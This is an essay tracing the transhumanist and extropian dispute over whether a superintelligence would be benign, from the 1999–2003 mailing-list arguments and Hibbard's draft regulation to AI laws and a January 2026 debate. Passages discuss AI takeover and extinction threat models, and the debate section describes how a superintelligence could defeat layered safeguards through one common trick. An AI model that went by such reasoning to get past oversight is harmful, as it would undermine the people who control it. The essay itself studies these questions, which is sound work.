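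He also predicted that attempts to slow research would stop nonprofits and universities before companies, companies before armies, and democracies before rogue states. Leitl said that if an AI was about to take off, he would recommend an emergency shutdown or a "liberal application of high explosive". Yudkowsky asked how Leitl would justify those instructions to another human.

### Who would own the most powerful AIs?

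Leitl feared control by a few programmers, but Hibbard thought the programmers' employers would decide. Hibbard (2003) posted his objections on 9 May in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*. *Creating Friendly AI* had predicted that any regulations Congress adopted would be unworkable, and had argued that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were most likely to handle Friendliness well. Hibbard answered that history shows it is dangerous to trust individuals' good intentions.

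He expected the most powerful AIs to run on computers costing $5 billion, not on a researcher's $5,000 desktop. Companies would design their AIs to pursue profit, and governments would want political and military power. Individual researchers might have the crucial ideas, but they would publish them, sell them or work for hire, or a government would seize them. He wrote that the dangerous AIs would be those "capable of developing close personal relations with huge numbers of people". He thought only a strong public movement could force the AIs' owners to protect everyone's interests, through laws and an agency to enforce them.

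He also complained that SIAI's guidelines used terms such as "valid", "good", "mistaken" and "programmers' intentions" without defining them rigorously, so a company could define them to suit itself. Since an AI would need to be superintelligent before it could work out what Friendliness meant, he asked what values would guide its learning until then.

Yudkowsky replied within hours that "there is nothing to fight over". He argued that people who know how to give an AI any set of values also know how to give it values that represent humanity as a whole. He found it hard to believe that anyone who had mastered something so difficult would use it for something as "small and mean" as profit or military power. He thought anyone who tried without mastering it would probably destroy the world, including themselves. He admitted that the theory was alarmingly incomplete. Until it was finished, he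 said, a young AI should stay out of the real world, but if it had to act, it might as well do what its programmer told it.

Yudkowsky had by then decided that a machine can be extremely intelligent and still have a trivial or terrible goal. Yet he assumed that people clever enough to control such a machine would also be generous. He argued that they would need to understand the prisoner's dilemma deeply, so they would know how to cooperate. But people who understand cooperation, like machines that understand it, may not need it if they are much stronger than everyone else.

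Hibbard's warning becomes more important if Yudkowsky's problem turns out to be soluble. If nobody knows how to give an AI reliable values, it hardly matters whether its owner wants profit or peace, because the AI can't be relied on to pursue either. The owner's wishes matter more as people get better at controlling AI.

Yudkowsky thought Hibbard's politics rested on six assumptions about AI, all of which he rejected. They included the ideas that AIs are only powerful tools, that everyone's AI will improve at about the same rate, and that government employees can look at a design and tell whether it is safe. Hibbard answered on 11 May that he had never said safe AI would be easy to build. But he wrote that people expect officials to judge the safety of nuclear power stations, and that unsafe AI was certain without officials to regulate AI.

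### Hibbard's draft regulation

On 26 May Yudkowsky said that no supporter of regulation had yet met his challenge to name one specific rule that a government could enforce and that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity. Three days later Hibbard answered with the rule about rewarding human happiness. It applied to any learning machine that could perform at least *N* operations per second, and he guessed that *N* should be about 10¹⁵.

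Hibbard described two ways to enforce this. Under the stricter one, only a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project could build these machines. The milder one would also license private projects, with inspectors working inside the design teams, and would make the designers prove they were complying. Powerful chips would detect when they were running in a large cluster and stop working unless the owner had a certificate of inspection. Treaties would ban military use and set up international inspections like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The police could find secret projects through informers, because big projects involve many people and some fall out.

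Hibbard admitted that he had no practical experience of regulation and that the scheme could fail if somebody achieved human-level intelligence with only 10¹¹ operations per second, or if Saddam Hussein bought a million PlayStations and hired AI designers. Critics also objected that regulation would hinder lawful projects and let outlaws win. Hibbard replied that outlaws would have to hide their computers and staff, while lawful projects would have government money.

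The draft answers the challenge to be specific, but the rule would have become outdated. Hibbard expected improvements in chips to run out at about 10¹² operations per second. A single Nvidia H100, a chip that AI companies have bought in huge numbers since 2022, performs roughly 10¹⁵ of the simple operations used in training. The definition of learning is also weak. Hibbard counted a system as learning if its responses to inputs change over time, but developers usually fix a language model's internal settings before they release it, so the rule would cover its training but arguably not its use. His idea of finding projects through their chips, staff and computing centres has held up much better.

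Yudkowsky's 2004 plan, Coherent Extrapolated Volition, dropped the undefined terms and had an AI work out what humanity would want if it knew more. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, called this an improvement but thought it still ignored politics. He argued that SIAI would have to build AI before Google, IBM, Microsoft, the US Department of Defense and the Japanese government did. Even if it succeeded, he expected the US government to take over the project and threaten its staff with prison if they continued. He said this had happened to the computer scientist George Davida after he applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977.

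Hibbard also pointed out that, under the plan, the machine was not to create a superintelligence if it could not reliably work out what humanity wanted. This precaution might be sensible for one machine, but it would not stop a competitor from creating a superintelligence by another method. He found it hard to imagine the calculation ever giving a single answer, since it had to cover many possible futures.

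### Owners and laws in 2026

Hibbard was right about who would build the largest systems. Companies such as Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI build them, and their data centres can cost far more than the $5 billion computers he imagined. Hundreds of millions of people talk to their chatbots, and some form close attachments to them. He was only partly right about values. OpenAI and Anthropic have published long descriptions of how their models should behave, which cover honesty and avoiding harm as well as being useful to customers. But the companies write these documents themselves, as he feared. The prediction that the US government would take over a leading AI company has not come true.

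Governments have also begun to regulate these systems. The table compares Hibbard's draft with the European Union's AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and with California's frontier AI law, SB 53, in force since January 2026.

| | Hibbard's draft (2003) | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Threshold** | Learning machines that perform 10¹⁵ operations per second | Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations in total | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in total, with most duties only for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million a year |
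| **Required values** | Human happiness | None | None |
| **Main duties** | Get a licence and admit inspectors, or leave the work to the government | Test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents | Publish a safety plan and follow it, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers |

The newer thresholds are much higher than they look beside Hibbard's. A machine performing 10¹⁵ operations per second would need more than 300 years to reach the EU's figure. New York's RAISE Act, which is similar to California's law, takes effect in January 2027. These laws make companies examine and disclose dangers, but none requires a company to get a licence before training a model or to prove that the model is safe. Lawmakers have shown that they can write enforceable rules about AI, but it is much less clear that these rules would stop a company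 from building an unfriendly superintelligence, which was the point of Yudkowsky's challenge.

Yudkowsky now wants much stricter rules than these. SIAI became MIRI in 2013 and spent years on the mathematics of reliable goals. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, he said he had never had much hope of going to an AI project at the last moment with results that would make its system safe. He thought the project would have to work from the beginning with far more concern than he saw anywhere. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication, because it thought technical research was very unlikely to solve the problem in time. It now seeks an international halt to superintelligence development. In 2025 its researchers published a draft agreement that would limit the computing power used to train AI and have inspectors track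 the chips.

Hibbard had proposed international inspectors and controls on chips in 2003. MIRI's version forbids the work that Hibbard's would have licensed, and it doesn't depend on anyone knowing which values to give a machine. It also faces the objection Yudkowsky made to Leitl in 2002, that restrictions stop the most responsible researchers first. Yudkowsky answers that the halt must apply to everyone, including armies. In *Time* in 2023, he wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

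## How did the dispute divide the transhumanist movement?

In April 1999, Yudkowsky started a mailing list for people who wanted to create a superintelligence as fast as possible. At the time, he still expected a superintelligence to do what is right. In *LIST*, Yudkowsky (1999) called the extropians list the parent of the new one and repeated complaints that its members rarely discussed what to do now, that nobody who talked there had the resources to do anything, and that too many of the messages were poor.

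### The builders get their own list

The Singularitarian list opened on Sunday 11 April. Yudkowsky wrote "March" in the charter, but 11 March was a Thursday. He approved each member himself and wanted people with time, brains, influence or money. He thought Singularitarians had plenty of brains but too little money, so he was willing to admit "any random millionaire" who might be interested. Members were supposed to announce projects, ask for help and propose businesses.

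He barred debate about ethics and about whether a future is desirable in principle, and referred anyone who wanted such debate back to the extropians. A member could still briefly cite an ethical principle against a specific proposal. But the general case Bostrom had made the previous December for giving a superintelligence strong moral drives would have been off topic. The rule saved time if superintelligence was benign by default, but otherwise it meant that the people most eager to build one had agreed not to discuss the danger with each other.

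In July 2000 Yudkowsky founded SIAI with Brian and Sabine Atkins. He had put "Internet tycoons" first among the people he hoped to attract in the charter. Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, funded the institute's early work. SIAI's original purpose was to build a seed AI and so bring the Singularity closer. Yudkowsky's doubts soon changed its plans, and by the middle of 2001 its main publication was a design for Friendly AI.

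Yudkowsky also set up the SL4 mailing list in 2000. The name stands for "shock level four", the top of his scale of how startling a future people could contemplate calmly. The scale runs from comfort with existing technology at level zero to comfort with the Singularity at level four. Subscribers didn't have to persuade each other that superintelligence was possible, so they could argue about what goals it would have. He and Hibbard had most of their 2003 dispute there.

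Yudkowsky left the general discussion because he wanted to build something, and changed his mind about the danger only afterwards. The first separation therefore had little to do with whether superintelligence would be benign.

### From the Extropy Institute to LessWrong

The Extropy Institute's board closed it in 2006. According to the wiki doc.surf, the board considered the institute's mission "essentially completed". The claim makes more sense if the mission was to have people seriously discuss abolishing ageing and building a superintelligence, since neither had been achieved. The mailing list continued after the institute closed, and old subscribers still use its successors.

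The two sides were still speaking to each other in May 2006, when More and Yudkowsky both addressed the first Singularity Summit, a conference at Stanford that SIAI helped to organise. The investor Peter Thiel also spoke there, and that year he offered to match up to $100,000 in donations to SIAI.

In November 2006 Hanson started *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog about errors in human reasoning, and Yudkowsky became its most prolific writer. In early 2009 his essays moved to a new community site, Less Wrong, while Hanson kept the blog. Extropians had come to the debate about superintelligence through cryonics, nanotechnology or libertarian politics. Many new readers came to learn how to think more clearly, and found the argument among essays on probability and self-deception.

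Most later readers learned about the belief in benign superintelligence from Yudkowsky's 2008 essays, where he uses it as an example of a clever young man's mistake. Someone who read only those essays would hardly know that Lorrey, Molloy and Hanson had offered economic or evolutionary arguments that didn't depend on objective morality, although Hanson argued his own case on the same blog that year.

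The warnings also attracted people who wanted to build superintelligence. *Positive visions for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has credited Yudkowsky with getting him interested in the subject. Yudkowsky meant to make people careful, but anyone who believes superintelligence would be enormously powerful also has a reason to want to own it.

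### How common was the belief?

Nobody knows how many extropians expected a superintelligence to be benign, because no known survey of their mailing list asked. The 2002 poll that Hughes cites covered politics and the date of the next great breakthrough. In the charter of the Singularitarian list, Yudkowsky invited members to hold votes. But he had chosen them for their dedication to the Singularity, so a vote on benevolence would have told us little about extropians in general.

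Between 1998 and 2001, Bostrom, Leitl, den Otter and More all denied that superintelligence would automatically be good to people. Molloy's breeding plan implies that he didn't expect every AI to be friendly already. Lorrey came closest to believing that superintelligence would be benign by default, but he still wanted a kill switch. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that the good machine he envisioned would let anyone live.

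The criticism arose within the mailing list that these people shared. Fabulich and Broderick were questioning Yudkowsky's argument in 1998, two years before he began to doubt it himself. Goertzel found almost no support on the list for his idea that compassion is an ethical universal. The strong form of the belief, that intelligence alone makes a mind good, may never have had many defenders there.

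But people who post are a small and unusual part of any mailing list. If 20 of a list's 500 subscribers wrote about superintelligence and all 20 agreed, the share of subscribers who held their view could still be anything from 4% to 100%. People are also more likely to write when they disagree, so a belief that most subscribers took for granted might hardly appear in the messages. More didn't discuss a machine's goals in his 1998 principles. He may have assumed those goals would be good, or he may not have thought about them.

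Some of the messages are also missing. The public archive of the Extropians list lacks the first five years, and Yudkowsky told Singularitarians not to publish or quote any message from their own list unless the sender had marked it as public. People on that list were the most likely to assume that building a superintelligence was a good idea.

### One ideology or several?

Since 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres have argued that the optimists and those alarmed by superintelligence belong to the same family of ideologies. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism is a philosophy of expansion into space, and rationalism here means the community around Less Wrong. Effective altruists try to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Longtermists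 think that how our actions affect the distant future is among the most important considerations in ethics.

In "The TESCREAL bundle" (2024), Gebru and Torres trace all seven ideologies to 20th-century eugenics. They argue that both AI optimists and people who fear extinction use the prospect of utopia or apocalypse to justify building dangerous systems, and that both draw attention away from people AI is already harming. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* similarly places accelerationists, who want to speed technology up, about an inch from effective altruists on an imagined map of ideologies five feet across. It places both about three feet from researchers who study biased algorithms and the exploitation of workers.

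Part of this is true. The same few hundred people on one mailing list produced much of the early writing on both sides, and they had much in common. Brennan grants this in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a critical reply in the magazine *Asterisk*. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that those who delay it will be responsible for deaths, but both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will strongly shape it, and that intelligent descendants of humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections.

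Brennan complains that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of everyone in it. An effective altruist may worry about AI without wishing to become posthuman. Brennan also argues that the important disagreements between Torres and longtermists are about facts. Whether someone worries more about AI than about climate change depends on whether they think AI could drive us extinct within 30 years, whatever their philosophy. Torres criticises Yudkowsky for advocating the threat of military force, but also supports a moratorium on AI research. Brennan asks how anyone could enforce a moratorium without some threat of that kind.

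Hughes had spent years criticising extropian politics from the left, but he and Eli Sennesh called the thesis a conspiracy theory that groups together philosophies with incompatible principles. Oliver Habryka, who runs Less Wrong, said he had never met a cosmist.

The history of SIAI supports Gebru and Torres's account for some years but not for others. In 1998 Yudkowsky argued that the danger of extinction was a reason to build a superintelligence quickly, and in 2003 Bostrom still thought that building one soon might be the best protection against other dangers. Both arguments are close to the pattern Gebru and Torres describe. But Yudkowsky now wants governments to forbid the work, and it is hard to see how that justifies building anything. Gebru and Torres also group together people who hold opposite views on whether a superintelligence would be benign. That difference matters a great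 deal to a government deciding whether to allow the research, though it may not matter to a critic who wants to know why tech companies neglect present harms.

The claim about eugenics has some basis, since Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was a leading member of the British Eugenics Society. However, this origin doesn't show what later transhumanists believed. Max More made self-direction one of his principles, and most extropians would have been horrified if a state had decided who could have children. Gebru and Torres could answer that private choices can also produce eugenic results, but that is a different criticism from saying that transhumanism descends from eugenics.

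Others draw the divisions differently. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* calls transhumanism "a distinctly schismatic discourse" and considers it futile for More to defend his version as the true one. *Transhumanism and AI toward prosperity or extinction* sorts transhumanists into five categories by their attitude to AI, with Andreessen in one and Bostrom and Yudkowsky in another. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* argues that effective altruism and accelerationism both give a "thin philosophical veneer" to what the technology industry wanted to do anyway. This may explain why a company adopts a philosophy, but it can't explain the extropians, because most of them had no AI company to defend in 1998.

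### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on Twitter in 2022. Its best-known founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posted as Beff Jezos. He and his friends published its basic argument, which starts from physics, as *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They cite a theory that matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture more usable energy from its surroundings and disperse it. In their account, living things do this, intelligent ones do it better, and companies and states do it on a larger scale. They call capitalism a form of intelligence because it directs resources to organisations that are useful to civilisation as a whole. They conclude that people should help the process along, or follow "the will of the universe".

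Much of this would have been familiar to readers of the extropians list. More's idea of "spontaneous order" already linked evolution and the market, and Leitl and Molloy had argued about evolving machines. Moravec had asked people to welcome their mechanical successors, and the *Notes* compare people who fear such successors to a species afraid of its own evolutionary offshoots.

Many extropians hoped to leave biology behind by uploading. Effective accelerationists (e/acc) are therefore mistaken, at least about extropians, when they say they differ from transhumanists because they have no special loyalty to biological life. Max More also objected to this contrast when he announced an essay on e/acc in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, on 2 November 2024. He found "unacknowledged roots in extropian transhumanism" in the movement and objected to following the will of the universe, but still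 judged e/acc more right than wrong. He proposed his own variant, "long/acc", which would accelerate research on extending life.

His objection to appeals to the will of the universe resembles his 1998 criticism of faith in outside forces, since the *Notes* describes e/acc as being about "having faith in the dynamical adaptation process". A reader made a similar objection in a comment, imagining a doctor who refuses to treat your mother's cancer because it is the will of the universe that her body should nourish other living things. This is a serious problem for extropians, who wanted above all not to die, because a process that favours whatever spreads fastest may not keep any particular person alive.

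The accelerationists' appeal to biology has the same weakness. They cite Fisher's theorem, which says that average fitness rises faster the more fitness varies within a population, and infer that governments should not suppress variety by regulating new technology. For example, if half of a population leaves one descendant each and the other half leaves three, the average is 2. In the next generation, a quarter are of the slow type and three quarters of the fast type, so the average is 2.5. If everyone had left two descendants, it would have stayed at 2. But "fitness" in the theorem means only the number of descendants. After ten generations, the slow type in this example makes up about one in 59,000 of the population. If people are the slow type and machines the fast one, average fitness rises while people become a tiny share of the population.

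The *Notes* also claim that nobody needs to worry about superintelligent "zombies", machines that think without being conscious, because conscious machines would outcompete them. That would rule out Good's 1970 case of a thriving machine society in which nobody feels anything. The accelerationists suggest that consciousness appears by itself once intelligence is large and complex enough, but they give no evidence for this and don't explain what a conscious machine could do that an equally intelligent zombie could not.

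Some extropians have taken up the label. Giulio Prisco, who met More through the list in the late 1990s, quotes the *Notes* approvingly in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*. In his introduction to Turing Church's *A conversation with Max More*, he recalls loving the old list's optimism but finding its forecasts unrealistic, and says recent progress in AI has made him far more hopeful. Others want neither to accelerate blindly nor to stop. The futurist David Wood answered More's 2023 essay on AI as an "existential opportunity" in *The rise of AI beware binary thinking* (2023). He wanted people to study where regulation had worked or failed in other industries, and in what ways AI has no precedent. More disputed Wood's framing of his position in a comment.

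### The reunion of January 2026

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and several people who had known Yudkowsky on the lists responded. Goertzel wrote in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* that neither the book's arguments nor the main point of his reply was new. He accepts that nobody can be certain AI won't cause human extinction, but thinks it a huge leap from there to "everybody dies". Clark (2025), who recalled being on a list with Yudkowsky and Goertzel in the late 1990s, sided with Goertzel in *Why Yudkowsky is probably wrong*.

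On 9 January 2026 Yudkowsky debated More, Sandberg and Vita-More online. In *AI and Human Change*, Vita-More (2025) had invited people to hear "four longtime friends with different views". On her Human+ AI Project website, however, she criticised Yudkowsky's position, writing that he treats a possibility as inevitable, and that metaphors such as the paperclip maximiser assume rigid goals and leave out the feedback and oversight that shape real systems.

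Prisco reported on the recording in Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) and said openly that he belongs to the transhumanist camp. Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026) is an unsigned summary. The two differ on small points. In Prisco's version, for instance, both Sandberg and Yudkowsky thought they might have invented the paperclip maximiser, while the summary has only Yudkowsky claiming it. They agree on the main positions:

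| | What they expect | What they favour |
|---|---|---|
| **Yudkowsky** | A superintelligence built with anything like current methods will kill everyone. | A worldwide halt, and more intelligent humans |
| **More** | AI carries risks, but so does doing without it. | Going ahead, with informed risk-taking |
| **Sandberg** | The danger is real, but imperfect safeguards may be enough. | Many layers of protection |
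| **Vita-More** | People and machines will adapt to each other. | Giving some weight to what machines prefer |

More argued that everyone alive is dying of ageing, and that AI might prevent it. The strength of this argument depends on how dangerous AI is. Ageing kills roughly 100,000 people a day, or about 365 million in ten years. Suppose a superintelligence would end ageing as soon as it existed, and nobody would find a treatment without it. With just over 8 billion people alive, a ten-year delay would then save more lives than were lost to it if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than about 4.5 percentage points. Both assumptions favour More, since scientists can use existing AI in medical research during a delay. Yudkowsky thinks extinction is close to certain without a delay, so by his estimate the delay is easily worth it. He told the others that they had "factual predictive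 differences here, not value differences", and that seems right for this part of the dispute.

More and Yudkowsky weigh freedom differently. More feared that only a global authoritarian regime could stop AI. Yudkowsky described a treaty under which the United States and China would bomb data centres in a country that refused to comply. He would count it a success if humanity survived, even if that meant a conventional war.

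More also asked why several AIs with different training and starting points should all end up hostile to people. In 1998 Yudkowsky had expected very different minds to converge on what is right, but More now accused him of expecting them to converge on goals that would be fatal to people. Yudkowsky answered that something with a thousand goals, none of them friendly to you, will look to you just like something with one. So the AIs could all be dangerous without agreeing on anything, if none of them valued people. How likely that is depends on how well training can make them value people.

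Sandberg relied on what engineers call the Swiss cheese model. Every safeguard has holes, but a threat has to pass through a hole in each of them. If five independent safeguards each stop 90% of attempts, only one attempt in 100,000 gets through. This calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If a single trick defeats all five 1% of the time, one attempt in a hundred gets through, and adding similar layers doesn't help. A superintelligence would look for such tricks. Sandberg conceded that the safeguards would eventually fail, and thought the practical question was how many layers people could build.

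Vita-More wanted a "bilateral" alignment, in which people also consider the preferences that machines express. Prisco described the hope as peaceful coexistence built on trade and concessions, which is close to what Lorrey expected in 2000. "We're all good people," Vita-More told the others, adding that they had known each other for decades and were not aligned. Prisco took this to show that some misalignment is harmless, or even useful. But the four have similar brains and roughly equal power, and none could get rid of the other three.

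Prisco reported that Yudkowsky now regards Friendly AI as a failed project. According to the unsigned summary, this is because he had meant researchers to build a mind from scratch with a design they understood, but the field went straight to "black boxes", systems whose workings nobody can follow. He also no longer trusted people to succeed even with a transparent design. Earlier, in *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he said he had worked since 2001 on how to shape a powerful artificial mind so that it doesn't kill everyone, and had more or less founded the field. He thinks that hardly anyone tried to design a benevolent mind, and that those who did, including himself, failed. He has not returned to his earlier belief that benevolence will appear without design.

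Yudkowsky was more hopeful about enhancing humans, because many people start out friendly and others can check whether they stay that way as they become more intelligent. He imagined a hundred extremely cautious uploads who would modify one of their number, watch what happened and proceed from there. In 2002 he had doubted that anyone could finish uploading people before somebody built an AI, which is one reason his plan now needs the treaty. He now shares something like More's old preference for augmenting people, but he wants augmentation instead of AI, while More is willing to have both.
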